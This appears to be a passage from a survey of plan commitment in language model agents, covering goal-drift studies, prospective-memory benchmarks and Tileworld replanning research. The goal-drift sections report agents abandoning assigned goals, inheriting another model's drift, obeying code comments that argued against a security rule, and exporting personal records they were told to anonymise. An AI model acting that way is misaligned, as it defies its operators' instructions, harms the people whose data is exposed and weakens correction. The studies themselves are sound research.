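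In the adversarial pressure setting, the agent read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders for 30 quarters. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal. In the goal switching setting, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its environmental goal, and to return to cutting emissions once the firm's assets passed a threshold. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues scored the ten quarters after it, which brought the longest runs to more than 100,000 tokens.

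They used two scores, both from 0 (no drift) to 1:

```
drift through actions  = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)
drift through inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)
```

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks suited to its goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio in stocks suited to the competing goal. The baseline is a run without pressure or a goal switch. If an agent puts 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure, it scores 0.2 for drift through actions.

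When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, all four models drifted under pressure, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to cut emissions, the scores were 0.25 to 0.37. Calling the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to make money might still think stakeholders' complaints matter.

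Goal switching was harder, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through its actions in 240 runs, and after the longest profit phase its only drift was failing to sell a few old holdings. Agents generally drifted more by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. They took this as a sign that models copy the pattern of earlier replies, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Copying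 would also explain why switching goals is harder than resisting pressure alone, since an agent can resist pressure by repeating what it did last quarter but has to act differently to switch goals.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They used a more explicit prompt and scored the agent's portfolio in each quarter:

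```
drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable − unsuitable) / total budget
```

A portfolio of only suitable stocks scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and a portfolio of only unsuitable stocks scores 1. This score returns to 0 if the agent corrects its portfolio, unlike Arike and colleagues' score for actions, which is cumulative.

Menon and colleagues pressured models for 30 quarters to give up their assigned goal of profit for the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from the goal, while drift in every newer model stayed at or near zero. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten quarters, a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The system prompt still gave profit as the only goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

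In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. They counted the model as having switched if its average drift from the old goal over the next ten quarters was above 0.8.

| Model | Under pressure, with its own history | After taking over a drifted run | After the goal in the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
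| GPT-5.1 | Kept the goal | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept the goal | Recovered | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept the goal | Drifted | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Kept the goal | Recovered only in part | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kept the goal | Did not reliably recover | Kept the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Kept the goal | Recovered only in part | Usually switched |
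| Qwen3-235B | Kept the goal | Drifted | Kept the old goal |

The 2026 results cast doubt on the suggestion from the 2025 results that drift is a weakness of less capable models and will disappear as models improve. The newer models rarely make the first departure from their goal, so their own transcripts contain nothing to copy, but many of them continue a departure that another agent made. A low drift score under pressure may therefore show only that the agent has been consistent so far. Arike and colleagues had already seen a small version of this when Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted after continuing GPT-4o mini's transcripts. A harness that hands a long task from a cheap model to a stronger one could also pass on the drift.

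The takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, so its results may depend on details of that run. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent ranked patients, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover after a similar takeover. Menon and colleagues finished their experiments in February 2026, and later models may do better.

Some agents were scored as drifting although they still had the right goal, at least in what they wrote. In takeovers after a goal switch, most models named the right goal and spent each new budget on it but did not sell the stocks they already held. In one ordinary goal-switching run, Qwen3-235B recognised that two holdings were poor but kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". These agents would count as persistent under Cohen and Levesque's definition, which does not require an agent to act. Clearer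 evidence for the prediction comes from cases in which Qwen3-235B took over a drifted run and wrote about the fund's commitment to sustainability as though that had been its assignment.

### Intentions for later

Some intentions have to wait for a time or an event. A BDI program can store this condition with the intention and check it in every cycle, whatever else the agent is doing. A language model agent has to detect the condition itself, usually while working on another task. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory.

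*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test of prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, into a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and can also carry out any of the week's 81 tasks that are due. One task is to send an email at 11:50, and another is to fill in a form when a portal posts it. The menu of actions mixes real tasks with lures, and the agent sees the clock, its email and nine other channels only if it asks. The score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct actions, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number missed.

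Eight models averaged 60.0 percent without help. The best of the eight set-ups let the agent turn on periodic prompts to check the channels. With it, the models averaged 65.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 percent. Agents did worst on tasks whose cue appeared only in a hidden channel other than the clock. No set-up caught more than 16.7 percent of these, but that is mainly because the agents failed to look for the cue.

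The seven tasks announced on an earlier day are a better test of persistence. Agents without help completed 44.6 percent of them. With a to-do list in the context, they completed only 37.5 percent, although the list improved their overall score. The drop may have occurred because the list held at most five items and identified each by its number on the menu, which changed every day.

An agent may also remember something but fail to act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which a user mentions a fact early on, such as having put a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and later announces that they have arrived. GPT-4o answered direct questions about such facts with at least 98 percent accuracy in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, but at that length it raised them unprompted less than 40 percent of the time. The user had not asked for a reminder,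 so this is not quite a forgotten intention. In a separate test where the user had asked for one, GPT-4.1 gave the reminder every time in short conversations, but only 80.6 percent of the time at 40,000 tokens.

If rereading is the problem, storing intentions outside the model should help. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, stored each intention as a record of its trigger, action and status. Ordinary code tracked the status and filtered the records, while the model interpreted the text. On PM-Bench, DeepSeek-Chat's score rose from 67.7 to 82.9 percent. There were only seven tasks from earlier days, and the model went from missing four of them to missing none. The full run used about two and a half times as many input tokens, because the model had more records to read and made more queries.

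The improvement may have little to do with keeping intentions from one event to the next. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, built a similar store and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same benchmark from 52.2 to 76.0 percent. When they made the system discard its pending intentions at each new event, the score fell by only 2.2 points. The model could still read about the tasks in its context, which is fairly short in PM-Bench. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking whether an intention is due. A store might matter more in runs long enough for the context to be compacted, but neither experiment tested such runs.

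*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports a much larger effect. When an agent's store of commitments was removed, its rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 100 percent. However, the score compared the agent's behavior with a plan that the full system would have made. The agent without the store never saw that plan, so it is unsurprising that it didn't follow it. The result also comes from two runs of one game, and no agent in the study completed a level.

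### Whether an agent should resist drift

If the assigned goal is wrong, an agent that keeps to it firmly may do more harm than one that drifts. Menon and colleagues raise this concern, arguing that the risk of deception by AI agents is limited at present because agents cannot pursue a goal steadily for long, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

Their emergency room simulation gives some support to the concern. The assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones regardless of their condition, and critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step. An agent that ignored pressure to treat the sickest first scored zero drift, and most of the newer models showed low drift. The experiment shows that models will keep to a harmful instruction under pressure, at least in a simulation.

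The case for drift as a safeguard depends on drift moving agents towards something better. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that it sometimes does. The study gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a standing rule that favoured one value over another, with code comments that argued against the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. The model hardly ever drifted from security towards speed.

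The same experiment shows why such drift is a poor safeguard. Anyone able to add a comment to the code could invent a security concern and stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction. Grok Code Fast 1 also drifted towards harm, exporting personal records that it had been told to anonymise. In the takeover tests, agents moved towards whatever the earlier agent had been doing, which could as easily have been worse than the assigned goal.

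An agent can both resist pressure and accept correction. GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure and changed it when the system prompt changed, while Qwen3-235B kept its original goal in both cases. Qwen's failure to switch is weak evidence of stubbornness, because the change was unannounced and the model may have copied its earlier behaviour. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the new goal but mistook it for the original one, writing, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

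The worry about deception is mostly about goals that a model acquires in training without an operator assigning them. These experiments all assigned the goal in a prompt, so they are weak evidence of how firmly a model would hold a goal it acquired in training.

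## How often to reconsider a plan

In 1988, Bratman, Israel and Pollack described the trade-off between reconsidering a plan too often and too rarely, but they did not measure it. Researchers began to measure it soon afterwards in a simulated world called Tileworld. Designers of language model agents face the same trade-off when they decide how often an agent should make a new plan.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

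Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette presented the simulation in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a two-dimensional grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles, and earns points for each hole it fills. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at rates the experimenter sets. A hole may vanish when the agent is halfway to it, or a better one may appear nearby. The grid is deliberately artificial so that an experimenter can change one feature of the world or the agent at a time.

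Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified the game further. They removed the tiles, so the agent scored by reaching a hole. It always knew the state of the whole grid without any effort, and its plans were correct when it made them. But planning took time, and the grid kept changing while the agent planned.

Their measure of success was effectiveness:

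```
effectiveness = score / maximum possible score
```

Dividing by the maximum makes games comparable even if they offered different numbers of points. Each data point was the average of five games. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took, how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how many steps the agent took before replanning. A cautious agent replanned after one step, a middling one after four, and a bold one only after completing its plan.

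Bold agents were the most effective when planning was slow. Their lead shrank as planning became faster and the world changed more quickly. Much of this follows from the share of time an agent spends moving. If a plan takes *p* clock ticks to make, and the agent then executes *k* steps at one tick each, that share is *k*/(*k* + *p*). The table gives the share for a ten-step plan, with values of *p* chosen for illustration.

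| Steps before replanning | Time spent moving if planning takes 4 ticks | Time spent moving if planning takes 1 tick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cautious) | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 (bold) | 71% | 91% |

The bold agent moves more than three times as much as the cautious one when planning is slow, but less than twice as much when planning is fast. It also does worse when the world changes faster, because it spends many of its extra steps walking towards holes that are no longer there. A target with a 1 percent chance of vanishing at each step survives a ten-step walk about 90 percent of the time, but one with a 10 percent chance survives only about 35 percent of the time.

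Kinny and Georgeff also tried a bold agent that made one exception to its rule and replanned at once if its target disappeared. This agent beat the more cautious ones at every rate of change. It never walked to a hole that had vanished or stopped to replan while its target was still there. The exception works much like single-minded commitment, and it took very little effort to apply because the agent knew the hole had vanished without having to look.

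### Filtering in a harder Tileworld

The original Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about, because the agent had only one kind of goal and earned the same points however it filled a hole. Pollack therefore extended the game in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* before repeating the test. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and filling a hole with a matching tile earned more points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but doing so burned fuel faster, and it had to refuel at a gas station. It could also stockpile tiles at particular places on the grid.

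Pollack's agents differed in how strongly they filtered new options, using the kind of filter she had proposed with Bratman and Israel. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered anything before finishing its current plan, and the least committed one interrupted itself to weigh every change it perceived. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one square.

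More committed agents generally did better, as in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments. Beyond a certain point, though, more commitment did not help, and agents that already had little commitment did no worse with even less. The most committed agent was significantly more effective than the least committed one at nine of the eleven rates of change, but not at the slowest or the fastest.

As the world sped up, the advantage of commitment grew, peaked and then fell, though it never became negative. In a slow world, the agent has time to consider every option, so filtering saves little. As the pace rises, more options appear and the agent has less time to weigh them, so filtering helps more. But in a fast world the agent completes fewer of its possible tasks, so choosing good ones matters more, and a filter can hide a better one. At the fastest setting, both agents scored so poorly that the choice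 between them hardly mattered.

### Three predictions

In both sets of experiments, the world keeps changing while the agent thinks. The results support the earlier prediction, drawn from Rao and Georgeff, that a language model agent will achieve less under those conditions if it makes a new plan at every step. They also imply that the disadvantage of replanning this often should shrink as planning gets faster. If the world stops while the model thinks, replanning at every step should waste computation but not lower the score.

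For an agent that replans on a schedule, the best interval should be longer when planning is slow and shorter when the world changes quickly, so no single interval is likely to work well in all conditions.

The strongest prediction is that an agent should do at least as well by replanning only when something its plan depends on has changed as by replanning on any fixed schedule, and should need fewer calls to the model. The prediction is wrong if a fixed schedule clearly beats replanning in response to well-chosen changes, given the same model and planning time.

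### A test of planning commitment

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two strategies for how far ahead a language model should commit when it can see only part of its surroundings. A conservative agent relies only on what it has been told or has observed. It usually cannot see a way to the goal, so it plans as far as an intermediate point, such as an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there. An aggressive agent guesses whatever it doesn't know and plans all the way to the goal. It replans only when the environment rejects one of its actions.

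In Coin Collector, the first of the two test environments, the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms connect. Common sense doesn't help an agent predict these layouts, so Huang and colleagues generated 100 of them with regular patterns and gave some agents the statistics, such as that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 percent of cases. The second environment was a five-room version of ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. Its rooms had realistic contents, so a model could use what it already knew about where people keep things.

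The study tested DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, each in two roles. As a planner, the model writes the actions itself. As a formalizer, it describes the problem in a formal planning language, and a conventional program then finds the plan. The table shows the three models' average results as planners in Coin Collector.

| Strategy | Problems solved | Rejected or failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
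|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both strategies solved nearly every task. Conservative agents almost never attempted an impossible move, while aggressive agents with informative statistics needed about 40 percent fewer calls. Without the statistics, aggressive agents needed only about 13 percent fewer calls and failed far more often. The differences in calls and impossible moves both grew on longer routes, because conservative agents had to observe each room on the way and aggressive agents made more guesses that could be wrong.

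The pattern was similar for planners in ALFWorld. Qwen3.8-27B solved every problem with either strategy, averaging 5.9 calls and 0.1 failures per problem when conservative, and 3.7 calls and 2.7 failures when aggressive. As a formalizer, Qwen solved only 26 to 30 percent of the problems, and the conservative version failed more often than the aggressive one. The safety of conservative planning therefore depends on whether the model describes its situation correctly.

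Huang and colleagues also tried a planner that begins aggressively and becomes conservative after a certain number of failures. With statistics, it averaged about 1.0 failures and 2.9 calls in Coin Collector. They recommend aggressive planning when the agent has reliable background knowledge and can undo its mistakes, as on a familiar website, and conservative planning when a failed action may have serious consequences, as in a laboratory protocol.

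### Why this is only a partial counterpart

Huang and colleagues' aggressive and conservative agents differed in how much they assumed about things they had not seen. They therefore don't correspond to Kinny and Georgeff's bold and cautious agents in Tileworld, which had exactly the same knowledge and differed only in when they reconsidered their plans. For the same reason, the aggressive agent's reduction in calls is not equivalent to the bold agents' reduction in planning time.

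The conservative agent does not really reconsider its plans either. It carries out each segment in full, then calls the model again because it has reached the end of what it knows. The aggressive agent replans when an action fails, so it already has a trigger like the one that improved Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent. The study includes no agent that keeps following its plan after an action fails, and none that reconsiders a plan that is still working.

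The statistics also complicate the comparison, because only aggressive agents received them. Huang and colleagues withheld them from conservative agents because, they argued, using a probability to choose which room to explore would itself be a commitment. The 40 percent saving therefore reflects both committing to a long plan and having the statistics. An agent that used the statistics to choose its next room, then looked around before continuing, might have gained much of the benefit with fewer failures. Huang and colleagues leave that agent to future work.

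Nothing in either environment changes unless the agent changes it. A rejected move leaves the agent where it was, and a slow answer carries no penalty. Given the Tileworld findings, the similar success rates are therefore to be expected in these static environments, but they do not show which strategy would do better in an environment that changes on its own.

### Knowledge that costs something

Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent could replan the moment its target vanished because it always knew the state of the grid. A language model agent has to get information about its environment through its tools, and the harness has to show that information to the model. A delay in either step delays the new plan.

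In Coin Collector, a move took the aggressive agents into a different room from the one named in their plan in 20 percent of their planning rounds. The plan was now wrong about the building's layout, but the harness kept executing it. In 805 of these 809 rounds, the model could not replan until the environment rejected a later action. A BDI interpreter that checked the agent's location against the plan after each step could have stopped sooner without calling the model.

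A model may not use the facts it is shown. When Gemini-3-Flash was an aggressive formalizer, the statistics reduced its wrong guesses about unseen connections, but errors that contradicted something it had already been told or observed rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. It sometimes restored a connection that was likely according to the statistics, even after finding that the connection was absent. In a classical agent, the observation would have overwritten the earlier belief. A model that treats a probability almost as a fact may replan at the right moment and still make the same mistake. The statistics in this study were accurate for the set of problems as a whole, so inaccurate ones could cause more errors.

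### Plans that are wrong from the start

In Tileworld, a plan could go wrong only because the world changed. Language models also write plans that are flawed from the start, so replanning can correct mistakes in the original plan as well as respond to changes in the world.

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared web agents' plans with human plans. Before the agents had explored the site, 60.6 percent of their plans in ordinary language matched the human ones perfectly. After one round of replanning, 56.1 percent did, and the plans had gained extra steps. Yet the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals with the new plans. They had learned how the site worked by trying to use it, and this seems to have helped more than the extra steps hurt.

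The benefit of correcting a faulty plan can be large enough to reverse the Tileworld ranking. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) tested a controller that pushes an object across a surface. Like a language model agent, the controller plans from imperfect knowledge, because it predicts the object's movement with a learned model. It succeeded in an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 29.4 when it replanned every two steps, 16.8 every four steps and 12.9 every six. The small difference between one step and two could be chance, so replanning every two steps may be good enough. Waiting longer was clearly worse, because the controller kept acting on unchecked predictions.

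On the other hand, a new plan from an unreliable planner can be worse than the old one. *Learning When to Plan*, a 2025 paper about training agents to choose when to plan, includes this in its account of what planning costs:

```
C_plan  = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise
C_noise = k × (planning frequency) × (1 − average plan quality)
```

Here *k* sets how much the instability matters. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) presents the formula for C_noise as conceptual and does not measure C_noise directly, but it identifies a problem that Kinny and Georgeff's agents never faced. Their cautious agent lost time by replanning, but each of its new plans was correct. A language model agent that replans too often could abandon a sound plan for a poor one.

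Faulty plans therefore make it more useful to check a plan against the world, but riskier to start afresh. That risk is less serious if the agent can repair part of the plan and keep the rest.

### When the world does not wait

The latency penalty in the formula above is usually zero in tests of language model agents, because the environment pauses for each turn. This removes the main reason that Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents did badly. A few newer experiments keep the environment running while the agent decides what to do.

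Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used three games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it shares a kitchen with a scripted partner. The game advances each time the model has produced a fixed number of tokens, even if the model is still thinking. If the model has no action ready, the game supplies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

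Their planning agent, built on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had no limit on how long it could reason before executing a sequence of actions. When the time allowed per game step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, its average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent planned, so the plan was out of date and led the snake into a wall. A reactive agent, built on the faster DeepSeek-V3, chose a single action within the time available. Time pressure did not affect its score, but harder games reduced it from 0.89 to 0.15 because the agent did not look far enough ahead.

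This result is compatible with Kinny and Georgeff's finding that bold agents did best when planning was slow, because the agents saved time in different ways. Every agent in a given Tileworld experiment took the same time to make a plan, so replanning less often always saved time. Wen and colleagues' reactive agent saved time by thinking less on each occasion. Their planning agent took so long that its plan could be out of date before the first step. It also had no rule for stopping when something went wrong, so it most resembles the bold agent that keeps walking towards a hole that has vanished. Designers of language model agents have to choose how long each round of planning should last as well as how often to plan.

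Wen and colleagues did better by running both kinds of thinking at once. One thread plans without interruption, while another reads the latest observation and the unfinished plan and picks the next action. This combined agent scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 in the hardest games. It also beat the other agents when a real clock replaced the token count. However, the game then advanced only once every six minutes, about as long as the DeepSeek service took to produce 8,000 tokens. Faster models would change the point at which long planning stops helping.

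Training also makes a difference. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and Frogger, another game about crossing traffic. A version trained on games that waited for its moves lost at least 97 percent of its reward when the games moved fast. Training on games that kept moving raised its Snake score from 0.16 to 0.56 at a moderate speed, where the game advanced every 200 tokens.

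Schneider and colleagues then let new observations enter the context while the model was still reasoning, and the score rose again, to 0.94. The agent could now notice that the situation had changed and alter its plan before acting on it. Kinny and Georgeff's scale from bold to cautious does not capture this, because it measures only the number of steps between one finished plan and the next. In faster games, the extra observations raised the score by only 0.03 to 0.05, and most of the later improvement came from a training schedule that increased the speed gradually.

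Planning time can also grow during a run. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a navigation test in which one planning call took 2.3 seconds for a single agent and 29.7 seconds for a group of eight, whose messages and histories all went into the prompt. According to the Tileworld findings, an agent whose planning slows in this way should replan less often as its context gets longer.

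Liu, You and colleagues built a controller that forces it to wait. The controller allows a new plan only if

```
trigger  AND  steps since last planning call ≥ cooldown
         AND  steps since last change of plan ≥ commitment period
```

It can relax these conditions after repeated failures, much as an override lets an option past Bratman and colleagues' filter. It also shortens the prompt by removing the words it predicts will be least useful.

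They tested the system on a real robot arm. With no replanning, the arm picked up fruit in 8 percent of attempts. Unrestricted replanning raised this to 24 percent, with 3.4 new plans per attempt. The controller raised it to 40 percent, with 1.9 new plans per attempt. On a second task, pushing a T-shaped object, the success rates were 0, 12 and 32 percent, respectively. These results fit the prediction that some replanning is better than none and that selective replanning is better than constant replanning. They do not establish it, because the controller's calls were also faster, and its shorter prompts might account for much of the gain even if the robot had replanned just as often.

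### Schedules against events

Studies outside language models suggest that whether an agent should replan periodically or in response to events depends on the kind of plan it makes. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) simulated fleets of warehouse vehicles. When the planner looked ten seconds ahead, the fleet moved more goods if it replanned only after certain events than if it replanned periodically. The choice made little difference in a spacious warehouse, where vehicles seldom got in each other's way.

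The closest comparison for a language model planner comes from *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent cooks in a simulated kitchen with an unfamiliar partner. The language model chooses a skill for the agent, such as plating food, and ordinary code carries it out over many steps. If the partner switches to plating as well, the agent should find something else to do.

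Separate code estimates which skill the partner is using. It calculates how likely the partner's recent movements would be under each possible skill and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. It interrupts the agent when the partner does something improbable under the current estimate. To avoid reacting to every stray movement, it does so only if the estimate has been stable and confident and some time has passed since the last interruption.

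Goel and colleagues compared this trigger with three others, giving the planner the same information each time. The table shows their results averaged over two kitchen layouts, with three groups of partners per layout.

| When the agent replans | Average reward | New plans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts the estimate | 782 | 4 |
| Every ten steps | 788 | 51 |
| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 745 | 107 |
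| Another language model recommends it | 794 | 94 |

The rewards are too close to rank the methods, since results within a single setting often varied by several hundred points. Replanning on a contradiction did about as well as the fixed schedule with roughly a twelfth as many new plans, which supports the prediction about events. In a third layout, every method scored too badly for the comparison to be of much use.

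Which event triggered replanning mattered as much as having a trigger event. An agent that replanned whenever its partner finished a skill or held a relevant item made about twice as many new plans as the agent on a schedule, with no benefit. In Tileworld, the experimenters knew in advance that the agent should watch for its target disappearing. The designer of a language model agent has to work out what the agent's plan depends on and how the harness could detect changes in those conditions. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) uses a more general signal, making an embodied agent replan when a staleness score reaches a threshold.

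Agents that replanned a hundred times per episode scored as well as the one that replanned four times, so time spent replanning evidently did not lower the score. This makes the result weaker than Kinny and Georgeff's, where the well-chosen trigger also improved the score. In Wen and colleagues' version of Overcooked, the game keeps running while the model thinks. Testing the same four triggers there, with the same model, would repeat the 1991 experiment much more closely.

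Goel and colleagues also tested whether the code has to interrupt the agent, or whether telling the model about the partner is enough. One version put the estimate in the planner's prompt but never used it to interrupt the agent, while another used it to interrupt the agent but left it out of the prompt. The second version earned more in five of the six settings, with an average reward of 724 against 639, though the results again varied widely.

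Without the interruption, an agent can have information that should change its plan and still not stop to plan again. ProAgent, an existing language model agent, has no such interruption. In the more open of the two layouts, it identified the partner's skill correctly 78 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Goel and colleagues' agent. But it chose or continued an unsuitable skill despite a correct estimate at 41 percent of decision points, compared with 20 percent for theirs.

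## Telling when reconsideration is worth its cost

An agent that replans in response to events has to work out which events matter to its plan. In the late 1990s, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons proposed a general standard for judging when an agent should reconsider.

### The optimality condition

By this standard, an agent is optimal if it deliberates whenever doing so would change its intentions, and never otherwise. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, in *Intention reconsideration in theory and practice*, describe the agent with functions that make the condition easy to write down. For an agent with beliefs *b* and intentions *i*, the control function *M* chooses between deliberating and acting. The deliberation function *D* returns the intentions that the agent would have after deliberating. The condition is then

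```
M(b, i) = deliberate   if D(b, i) ≠ i
M(b, i) = act          if D(b, i) = i
```

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, list the four possible cases:

| | Deliberation would change the intentions | Deliberation would change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deliberates | Optimal | Wasted effort |
| The agent acts | Missed change | Optimal |

A delivery robot wastes effort if it stops to reconsider its plan at every corner of an empty corridor. But if it drives past a notice that the second floor is closed, it misses a change that could affect its plan.

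The agent cannot apply the condition directly, because the only certain way to know what deliberation would change is to deliberate. It needs a check that predicts the result, and Wooldridge and colleagues assume that this check uses far fewer resources than deliberation. Cariani points out that such a check must be imperfect. If it always predicted the outcome correctly, the agent would never need to deliberate.

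The condition also does not account for how much a change would gain. Under it, the repair robot Rosie would stop to compare repairing the old picture tube with replacing it, even though the gain would be too small to justify the time.

### A signal from the navigation system

An agent can check whether to reconsider with little extra computation by using numbers it already computes for another purpose. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) illustrates this with Milou, a simulated robot that collects potato crisps from rooms A and B of a food factory and takes them to a laboratory. Milou's navigation system rates how adequate its current route is, from 0 to 1, ten times a second. A separate BDI program chooses which room to visit and reconsiders when the rating drops.

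On the way to room A, Milou found the main door closed, and the rating fell to 0. The navigation system switched to a route through a cluttered corridor, which it rated at 0.2. The BDI program reconsidered and sent Milou to room B first. When Milou returned, the door was still closed and the rating fell again. The program reconsidered, found no alternative, and kept its intention to go to A.

The same signal triggered both deliberations, but by the optimality condition the first was right and the second was wasted. A low rating means that the current plan is in trouble, but whether deliberation changes anything also depends on the alternatives. The signal can also miss cases where deliberation would help. Parsons and colleagues note that the BDI program could not recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offered a shortcut, because these did not make the current route worse.

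### Deliberation as an action

An agent that doesn't know whether deliberation would change anything can still estimate whether it is worth trying. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action with a value of its own:

```
value of deliberating = expected gain over the current plan − cost of the time
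```

The agent deliberates if this value is positive, and otherwise carries out the next step of its plan.

Suppose that the current plan is worth 10 and deliberation costs 1. There may be an alternative worth 16, which the agent would find if it deliberated. If *p* is the probability that the alternative exists, the value of deliberating is

```
p × (16 − 10) − 1
```

At a 10 percent chance, this comes to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent should act. At 30 percent it comes to 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the agent should deliberate. The two choices are equally good when *p* is one in six, or about 17 percent.

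An agent that follows this calculation will often violate the optimality condition, even though its choices are the best it can make knowing only the odds. If deliberation has a 10 percent chance of finding a better plan, the agent keeps its current plan and misses a better one in one case out of ten. If the chance is 30 percent, the agent reconsiders, and in seven cases out of ten the deliberation doesn't improve the plan.

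In this example, even a check that reveals perfectly whether the alternative exists is worth using only if it costs less than deliberation. If the alternative has a 30 percent chance of existing, the check saves the agent a pointless deliberation, which costs 1, in seven cases out of ten, so it is worth 0.7. If the chance is 10 percent, the check lets the agent gain 5 (the improvement of 6 minus the cost of deliberating) in one case out of ten, so it is worth 0.5. With these payoffs, a perfect check is never worth more than about 0.83.

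### An agent that sets its own level of commitment

Schut and Wooldridge tested the method in Kinny and Georgeff's simplified Tileworld. Their adaptive agent used this rule:

```
deliberate if   distance to target  >  average distance / expected new holes
```

The average distance is the mean of the distances from the agent to every square on the grid. The agent uses the general rate of change, which the experimenters gave it, to estimate how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. If the target is 6 squares away and the average distance is 10, the agent continues when it expects one new hole, because 10/1 is more than 6, but deliberates when it expects two, because 10/2 is less than 6.

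They compared this agent with a bold one and a cautious one. Each run lasted 15,000 time steps on a 20-by-20 grid, and they ran 25 trials. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one in slowly changing worlds and worse in quickly changing ones. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change.

The adaptive agent lost most of this lead when planning took time. When each plan took four steps, the longest planning time tested, it was about as effective as the bold agent, while the cautious agent did much worse. Schut and Wooldridge argue that the adaptive agent was still better because it made far fewer moves. Making fewer moves matters if moves use fuel or money, but in this game they use only time.

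The rule may explain the lost lead. Russell and Wefald's formula subtracts what the agent loses by deliberating, but the Tileworld rule has no such term. When planning takes longer, more holes appear, so the rule makes the agent deliberate more often. Schut and Wooldridge found that the agent became less committed as planning slowed, and they considered this sensible because the world changes more during each round of planning. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that the agent should instead become more committed, since bold agents had their largest advantage when planning was slow.

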